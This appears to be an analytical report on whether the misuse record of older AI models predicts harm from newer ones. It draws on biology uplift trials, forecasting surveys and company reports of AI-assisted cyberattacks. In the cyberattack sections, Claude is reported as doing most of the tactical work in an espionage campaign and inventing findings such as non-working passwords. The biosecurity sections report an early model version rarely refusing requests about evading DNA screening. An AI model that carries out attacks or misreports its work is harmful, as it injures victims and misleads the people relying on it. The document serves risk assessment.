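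In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 characters and the scorer accepts it only if all of them are right. If accuracy per character rises from 80 to 99 per cent, the share of accepted answers rises from about 1 to 82 per cent. The ability then seems to appear suddenly on a graph of accepted answers, even though accuracy per character improved gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark turns a continuous score into a pass or a fail. It recommends looking for finer measures that change before the visible jump.

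Some jumps remain even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models at successive points in training, using accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. On all three, performance improved only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that rising above a baseline can matter in practice even on a continuous scale.

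A 20-step attack follows the same arithmetic as the 20-character answer. A researcher can smooth out the jump in scores by giving partial credit for an answer, but no change of measure removes the jump in successful attacks, because someone who completes 18 of the 20 steps towards a weapon still has no weapon. Harm could therefore rise steeply even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that capability rises smoothly.

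If the steep rise in harm comes from multiplying many smooth improvements, evaluators can track those improvements while the number of successful attacks is still zero. For example, Anterola and colleagues report that in one simulated network attack of 32 steps, the average number of steps completed rose over several model releases before any model finished the whole attack, which a record of completed attacks would not show.

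Other kinds of misuse allow partial success. A fraudster who deceives 3 per cent of targets instead of 2 per cent earns one and a half times as much. Fraud may therefore grow gradually from one model generation to the next even when the chance of a mass-casualty attack is about to rise steeply, so a gradual rise in common misuse is poor evidence that catastrophic misuse will also rise gradually.

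### Help that depends on what the user already knows

Most people may also be unable to get a model's help until capability is high, because they don't know what to ask. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, studied this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In December 2024, scientists published a 299-page report on why such bacteria could be catastrophic. Most of its authors were sceptical at first.

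Before the report on mirror bacteria came out, Esvelt asked twelve biologists who didn't know its findings to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten had an hour with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two had only the web. On a 100-point scale based on the report, the group with Claude averaged about 28 and the group without it about 43. The difference was not statistically significant, so the model gave no detectable help. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Esvelt, who knew the findings, then questioned Sonnet himself while trying not to give the answer away, and its summary of that conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, questioned the same way, scored 5.

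Esvelt proposed four stages. A stage 1 model, such as Haiku, can't work out the threat even when an expert who already knows about it asks the questions. A stage 2 model, such as Sonnet, can work it out, but only with such an expert. A stage 3 model could reveal the threat to experts who don't know about it, and a stage 4 model could reveal it to people with no training. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 is a large gain in capability but adds almost no harm, because the only people who can get the answer from the model already know it. The misuse record would therefore show equally little misuse at both stages. Harm could begin at stage 3, and Esvelt warned that models might go from stage 1 to stage 3 in a single generation.

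The experiment provides only limited evidence. It had twelve participants and covered one subject, and Sonnet graded the answers, including its own. Esvelt also couldn't be sure of having helped both models equally. Haiku and Sonnet were models of different sizes from the same generation, so their scores show a difference in capability but no progression over time. No model in the study reached stage 3 or 4, and Esvelt wrote that the stages are presumably gradients. The method is the most useful result, because it lets an expert who already knows a threat find out that a model has reached stage 2 while the model is still useless to everyone else, before any misuse could reveal this.

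### Estimates of the rise in risk

Quantifying the rise in harm takes more than testing models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct formula from capability to risk as desirable but not feasible, because the links between the two are too complex. It relies on experts' estimates of those links instead.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other AI capabilities had effects of similar size on the estimate.

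The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if, at the same level of capability, AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round refusals and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These experts therefore thought that how much harm rises at a given level of capability depends largely on safeguards.

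Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The 1.5 per cent estimate was for the risk in 2028 if models passed the test in early 2026, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the risk now. Respondents who expected that result after 2030 had to imagine AI advancing years faster than they expected, and part of the higher estimate may reflect that faster progress in general.

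A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe forecasts from 77 people, collected after models had passed the virology test. The median risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, so the fivefold rise had not appeared in these forecasts. However, this survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage.

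In the same survey, forecasters put the risk at 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices with AI help completed a set of laboratory tasks, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. The forecast risk rises roughly in a straight line with the novices' success rate, with no threshold. But the mechanisms above could still make that success rate rise steeply as models improve.

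Righetti's own estimate multiplies the number of people with the means to make a virus by four probabilities: that they could make it, that they would overcome practical obstacles such as detection, that they would try in a given year, and that the release would start an epidemic. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five, and counts an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths, so its results are not directly comparable with the survey's. Righetti put the annual risk at 0.15 per cent without the new capabilities. Without new safeguards, the risk rises to 1.0 per cent if AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack competently.

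In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises about sevenfold. The risk rises less because Righetti considers specialist biologists the most likely to try, and their number only doubles. On the central inputs, specialists account for roughly 70 per cent of the original risk but about a fifth of the risk in the scenario. In that case, even a good record of what specialists have done with older models would cover only a small part of the risk.

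Some of the inputs are based on data, such as the number of graduates and the death tolls of past pandemics. Others are largely judgement. Experts disagreed by orders of magnitude about how many graduates could make a virus. Righetti estimated how many people would try by using comparisons such as the rate of attempts to assassinate US presidents, and assumed that easier access would double the share of non-specialists who try. Without that assumption, the rise calculated from the central inputs is between four- and fivefold instead of sevenfold.

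The 90 per cent ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the new capabilities and from 0.15 to 13 per cent after. Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1 per cent before and 0.6 per cent after, but they had read Righetti's draft first, which may have moved their answers closer to its estimates.

The forecasters' record gives no simple correction for such estimates, because they have erred in both directions. They expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in practice. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, the median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks, and 5.2 per cent did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Anterola and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to support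 any numerical threshold.

Waiting would not quickly reveal the annual risk either. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

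## Biology: what tests of successive models found

Most estimates of biological risk depend on a guess about how much a model helps. Researchers can measure this in a controlled trial by giving the same tasks to two groups, one with AI models and one with only the internet, and comparing the results. They have run such trials on several generations of models, which is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a finding about one generation holds for the next.

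### Written plans and exam questions

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported an early trial of GPT-4, in which fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain either one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the US research institute RAND, reported a study in which 36 people wrote attack plans. One of the two models tested slightly lowered the plans' scores and the other slightly raised them, but neither effect was statistically significant.

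OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so its trial measured roughly what the model could do. RAND's participants used public versions and had trouble with refusals. RAND's result therefore reflects the models' safeguards as well as their abilities, and would not apply to the same models with the safeguards removed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, found notable gains for novices who used Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The gains contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But uplift studies of this period sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, and Anthropic noted in March 2025 that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would make it fail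 in reality. In a later trial, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial with Claude Mythos Preview and 33 experts. Those who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those who had only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, though Anthropic did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The ratio of the two scores, about 1.7, is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't mean the newer model helped less. With the internet group at 0.37, even perfect scores in the model group would give a ratio of only 2.7.

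The null results of 2024 did not predict what tests of newer models found within about two years, at least for written planning by experts. It is harder to say how much of the change came from better models, because the tasks, participants and safeguards also changed. In addition, a trial of 100 people that misses a small effect is compatible with a trial of 33 people that finds a large one.

Zhang and colleagues tested how people performed with and without models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Participants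 had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. They were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The fourfold gain starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post, puts accuracy at 5 per cent without the models and 17 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Perhaps more telling, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were not using the models to their full ability, and people who learn to use the same models better could gain more without a newer generation. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

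### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of hands-on laboratory work, unlike the tests described above. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Staff helped participants who got stuck. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, randomly dividing the same ten people would put at least three of the four successes in the o1 group about a quarter of the time.

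In the pilot's preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear once Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to o1. The results of a trial with the earlier version would also have reflected these errors.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well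 as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when the companies released them.

Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They received goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

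| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI models and five without completed all three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task. The difference was closest to significant for growing cells ($P=0.059$), and it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80 per cent with AI and 62.5 per cent without succeeded. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion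 rate on 21 of them.

So few people finished that the comparison on the main measure provides little evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to about 2.6 times as likely. A much larger benefit is unlikely for these models, tasks and participants.

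Zhang and colleagues had tested much the same generation of models as Hong and colleagues, but their interval begins at 2.63, just above where Hong and colleagues' interval ends. The measures differ, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, measured uplift apparently differed more between computer and laboratory tasks than it did across several generations of models in Anthropic's trials of written planning. An analyst therefore has to check whether a finding held for another task on the old model before asking whether it holds for a new model.

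The laboratory trial also left out parts of a real attack. Active Site supplied the premises, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. These choices would tend to make success easier than in a real attack. Other features of the trial made it harder for participants to benefit from the models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study between sessions, and had no software that combined the models with specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

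### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

The weak result has two main explanations. The models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice, in which case the result could stop holding as soon as better models appear. Or the novices may have lacked manual skill that no written advice can supply, in which case it should hold for several more generations of models.

The natural first interpretation of the trial was that laboratory work depends on manual skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn this work from mentors at the bench, through muscle memory and the senses, and that reading cannot replace this. The trial offered some support. Both groups named YouTube, where viewers can watch someone else's hands, as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Over the eight weeks, model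 users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Professional scientists report a similar contrast. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes research by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists used AI heavily but found it less helpful in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still lists limited hands-on skill among the significant barriers for non-experts and describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

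In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different account of the DNA task, the only task in which the group with AI did worse. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing anything by hand, a participant had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and choose a method for joining them. These steps can be done on a computer, and the models should have been good at them.

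Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that the obstacle was the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of correct and incorrect pieces and then used the incorrect ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the correct pieces in their last attempt, and 4 of these used a method that could not work. Only 29 had therefore reached the hands-on step with a workable approach. Their success rate was 41 per cent (12 of 29), about twice the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

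Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the failure to wrong advice from the models, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters for people who don't know what to ask.

The recount establishes less than it may seem to. It covers only the group with AI, so it does not show how often people with just the internet reached the bench with a workable approach. In the internet-only group, 18 per cent succeeded without any model to advise or mislead them. The 29 participants in the AI group who had a workable approach may also have been more able, in which case those who were misled would have succeeded less than 41 per cent of the time even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misled participants might have failed at the bench anyway, as 17 of the 29 with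 a workable approach did.

The models failed at choosing pieces of DNA, which is done on a screen, and seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends on touch and a trained eye. This pattern is harder to reconcile with the view that manual skill was the whole problem, because the models should then have helped more with the screen work. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet.

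*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by a SecureBio team with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argues more broadly that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If so, a lack of experience is a weak protection. The trial does not fully support either side. Most novices managed to grow cells, but fewer than one in five produced the virus, with or without AI.

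Repeating the study with current models could help show whether wrong advice or a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle in the DNA task. Under either explanation, more people would now reach the bench with a workable approach. Suppose all 60 who requested materials did. If wrong advice had been the main obstacle, the success rate among people who start the manual work with a workable approach would stay near 41 per cent, and about 25 people would succeed instead of 12. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, most of the additional 31 people would fail at the bench, so the total would stay not far above 12 and the success rate would fall towards 20 per cent.

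The share completing all three core tasks would be a poorer guide. Even if better advice doubled both this share and the success rate at the DNA task, the share would rise only from about 5 to about 10 per cent, and a trial of the same size would probably fail to distinguish that from the internet group's 6.6 per cent. A second trial could therefore produce another null result on the main measure despite a real change in success rates.

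Tests of newer models alone are suggestive but can't replace the repeat. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, because ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that earlier tests had mostly left out. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes where models still fall short. Interpreting a failed experiment lies between book knowledge and manual skill. If models become good at it, a novice will be able to get part of what people now call hands-on skill by uploading a photograph, though 40 per cent of the people with AI in the 2025 trial never uploaded one.

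### How forecasters responded

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. After they learned the outcome, it asked them again about the risk of an epidemic. Most had overestimated both the novices and the AI. The median virologist predicted that 30 per cent would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40 per cent with AI. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent.

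Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Parry and colleagues report that the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The trial produced two findings, one about AI and one about people and laboratories. The second is that fewer novices can do this work unaided than forecasters had thought, 6.6 per cent instead of 12. This is a fair reason to lower the estimate a little, because a given improvement from AI would then start from a smaller number of capable people. It will still be roughly true in 2028, whatever models exist by then.

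The finding about uplift deserves much less weight in a forecast for 2028. It concerns models that developers had replaced several times by late 2026, and the forecasters answered before anyone had shown that some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models avoid. A forecaster who lowered the estimate because "AI doesn't help novices in the lab" was applying that result to models two or three years newer than the ones tested.

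The size of the reduction is also surprising because Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as deliberate releases as human-caused. How well novices perform with a chatbot has little bearing on whether a virus escapes from a professional laboratory, or on what a trained virologist might do on purpose. A drop of one third in the total therefore implies a proportionally larger drop in the part that involves novices. But the trial can't explain the whole drop, because the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, and those estimates moved closer together.

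The forecasters did expect progress. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, but chance alone could move the result of a repeat outside that range. If the true rate were exactly 7 per cent, a group of 77 would produce three to eight successes (4 to 10 per cent) about four times in five.

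### Comparing one generation with the next

All these trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. A developer that instead compared each new model only with the one before it could overlook gradual progress. If each of five successive models made novices 15 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did, the fifth would make them about twice as likely to succeed as they were before the first ($1.15^5 \approx 2$), but a small trial would probably find no material difference at any step.

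Safeguards vary between the studies and don't always improve with newer models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the biological abilities of OpenAI's newest flagship, with no distinct step up from earlier models. But an early version, tested without the separate filters that surround the model, rarely refused requests about evading screening, which comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. If OpenAI had relied on the earlier model's results, it might have missed the lapse.

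Perhaps the biggest gap in the evidence is that laboratory trials have used novices. No laboratory trial of trained biologists appears to have been published so far, yet the people in Anthropic's biology cases were researchers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's view that the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also cites a survey of national security experts who saw the chief danger in AI's help for less skilled people. Trials of novices address that danger, but they can't show how much the same model helps someone who already knows how to run the experiment.

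Most of these difficulties would shrink if researchers gave an old and a new model to similar people at the same time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tried this outside biology in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because the task and the pool of participants were the same, the difference is attributable to the models, apart from chance.

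Nobody has published a laboratory trial in biology with this design, though one need not cost much more than Active Site's existing trial, which cost 1.9 million dollars. METR (2026) notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, and it proposes running such trials about every six months. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating its own trial and treats the 2025 results as a baseline. A repeat that used only new models would also have new participants, who by now have more practice with AI than the students had in 2025. If one group used the mid-2025 models again, assuming the companies still offer them, the researchers could separate the effect of newer models from the effect of participants' greater experience with AI.

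## Cyberattacks: a misuse record that changed between generations

Cyberattacks happen every day, and AI companies have reported since early 2024 on how attackers use their models. An analyst can therefore compare what the record from one period would have led people to expect with what attackers did with later models. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics against real ones in this way.

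### Attackers and AI up to the end of 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft published accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, corrected code and wrote simple programs. Their behaviour fitted OpenAI's earlier finding, from tests with outside security experts, that GPT-4 gave attackers little that public tools without AI did not.

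Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says the groups treated AI as "another productivity tool". Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored closely. But Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and presented these five as a sample. One of the Chinese groups also seemed to still be learning what the models were good for, so the small gains may have been due to inexperience as well as weak models.

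Google's record for the same period was similar. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, from January 2025, reports that state-linked groups from more than 20 countries had misused the Gemini chatbot but failed to find new techniques or software flaws with it.

### The reports of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, to steal data and extort money. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, to choose which data to take and to work out how much to demand. In another case, someone with only basic coding skills charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic believed that this person could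 not have made working ransomware without Claude.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools, so Claude mainly provided labour.

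Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and it estimated Claude's share of the work from the pace and pattern of requests. It named Claude Code but not the version of the model behind it, so the case is hard to assign to a generation. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

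Other companies reported less change. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. In November, Google's team for tracking hackers reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025). But in February 2026 the team's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains for the last quarter of 2025.

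These accounts can be reconciled because an attack can use familiar methods and still need far fewer people. A company that looks for new techniques will report little change, while one that looks at who does the work will report a great deal.

The gains also depended on who was using the models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most measures of completing a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

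The trial ran at about the time Anthropic was investigating the espionage campaign. The spies were well resourced and had built software around Claude that split an attack into small tasks and tracked progress. The trial's participants represented less skilled attackers, and half of those with AI ran into refusals. An analyst who saw only the trial would have underestimated what a professional group could do with that year's models, while the espionage case alone would have made novices with AI seem more capable than they were.

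### The reports of 2026

In May 2026 Google found criminals with a working zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for that month calls it the first such exploit that the group believes was developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) notes that the criminals' own errors probably also interfered with it.

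The model used is unknown, though Google does not believe it was Gemini. Google inferred that AI was involved from the style of the code, which included long explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers a wider range of attackers. In the spring, one French-speaking hacker with a political cause targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and kept automated searches for software flaws running while its members were away. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. Criminals suspected of belonging to a collective called ShinyHunters used one stolen access token to gain full control of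 a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, none of which is in Anthropic's most capable class. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled people only a year earlier. But the company had no comparison group, so nobody knows how far each attacker would have got without AI. Some of the claims, such as being able to control car chargers in people's homes, come from the attackers themselves.

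The September report distinguishes autonomy from harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the operations relied on a method new to defenders, and people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. The biggest change was that attacks cost less, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals would once have ignored.

Google saw a similar change. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the company's September findings that attackers were moving from simple questions towards more autonomous use of AI.

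### What tests of the models showed

The attackers in these reports did not have the strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, so tests are a better guide to its abilities than its misuse record. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, in a field where models were already improving quickly.

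*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the size of the jump in cyber capability. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

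Epoch found the practical gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than those tools.

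By May 2026 several people who had used or tested the model thought the alarm had gone too far. Early users told Axios that skilled people still had to direct such models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Quinn reports that the AI Security Institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Epoch also mentions the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

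Epoch answers the objection based on GPT-5.5 by pointing out that some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too easy for both models to show a difference between them. The need for skilled users is a stronger objection, because it limits how many people could do harm with the model. But that limit was already weakening. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, with simpler instructions.

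The evidence fits rapid progress with one fairly large step better than it fits a sudden break. There could still be a capability threshold, since harm can rise steeply while capability improves smoothly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz holds that Mythos is roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that cybersecurity has still crossed a threshold.

Models from one developer can also differ greatly. Epoch AI's data include a test of complete simulated attacks. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, succeeded in 36.7 per cent of its runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used nothing stronger than Opus models, so their record would be a poor guide to what similar attackers could do with Mythos 5.

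A working exploit does not always lead to widespread harm. According to SiliconANGLE, the criminals whose exploit Google found in May had planned a mass attack, but Google's warning and the criminals' own errors may have prevented it, and the software's maker has since issued a fix. This is only weak evidence against the more alarming predictions, because it is a single case and the outcome may have depended on how quickly defenders acted.

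### A forecast from the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, an analyst could have pooled all the misuse companies had reported and assumed that later models would produce similar misuse. The analyst would have felt fairly confident because the reports covered two years of heavy use.

| Forecast from the record to the end of 2024 | What companies had reported by September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
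| Attackers will use familiar methods | Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new one | Right |
| AI will save attackers some time on small tasks | One person targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 | Far too low |
| AI will advise, and people will carry out the attacks | Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in one campaign, and others later ran for hours or days with little supervision | Wrong |
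| AI will not find unknown flaws for attackers | Google found criminals with an exploit for one, and the Chinese-speaking group confirmed several in its own tests | Wrong |
| No AI-enabled attack will cause mass casualties | No such attack is publicly known | Right |

The analyst would have been right about the methods but wrong about how much of the work AI could do. That mistake matters more to anyone planning a defence, because the number of attacks to expect, and who will launch them, depend on how much of the work AI can do.

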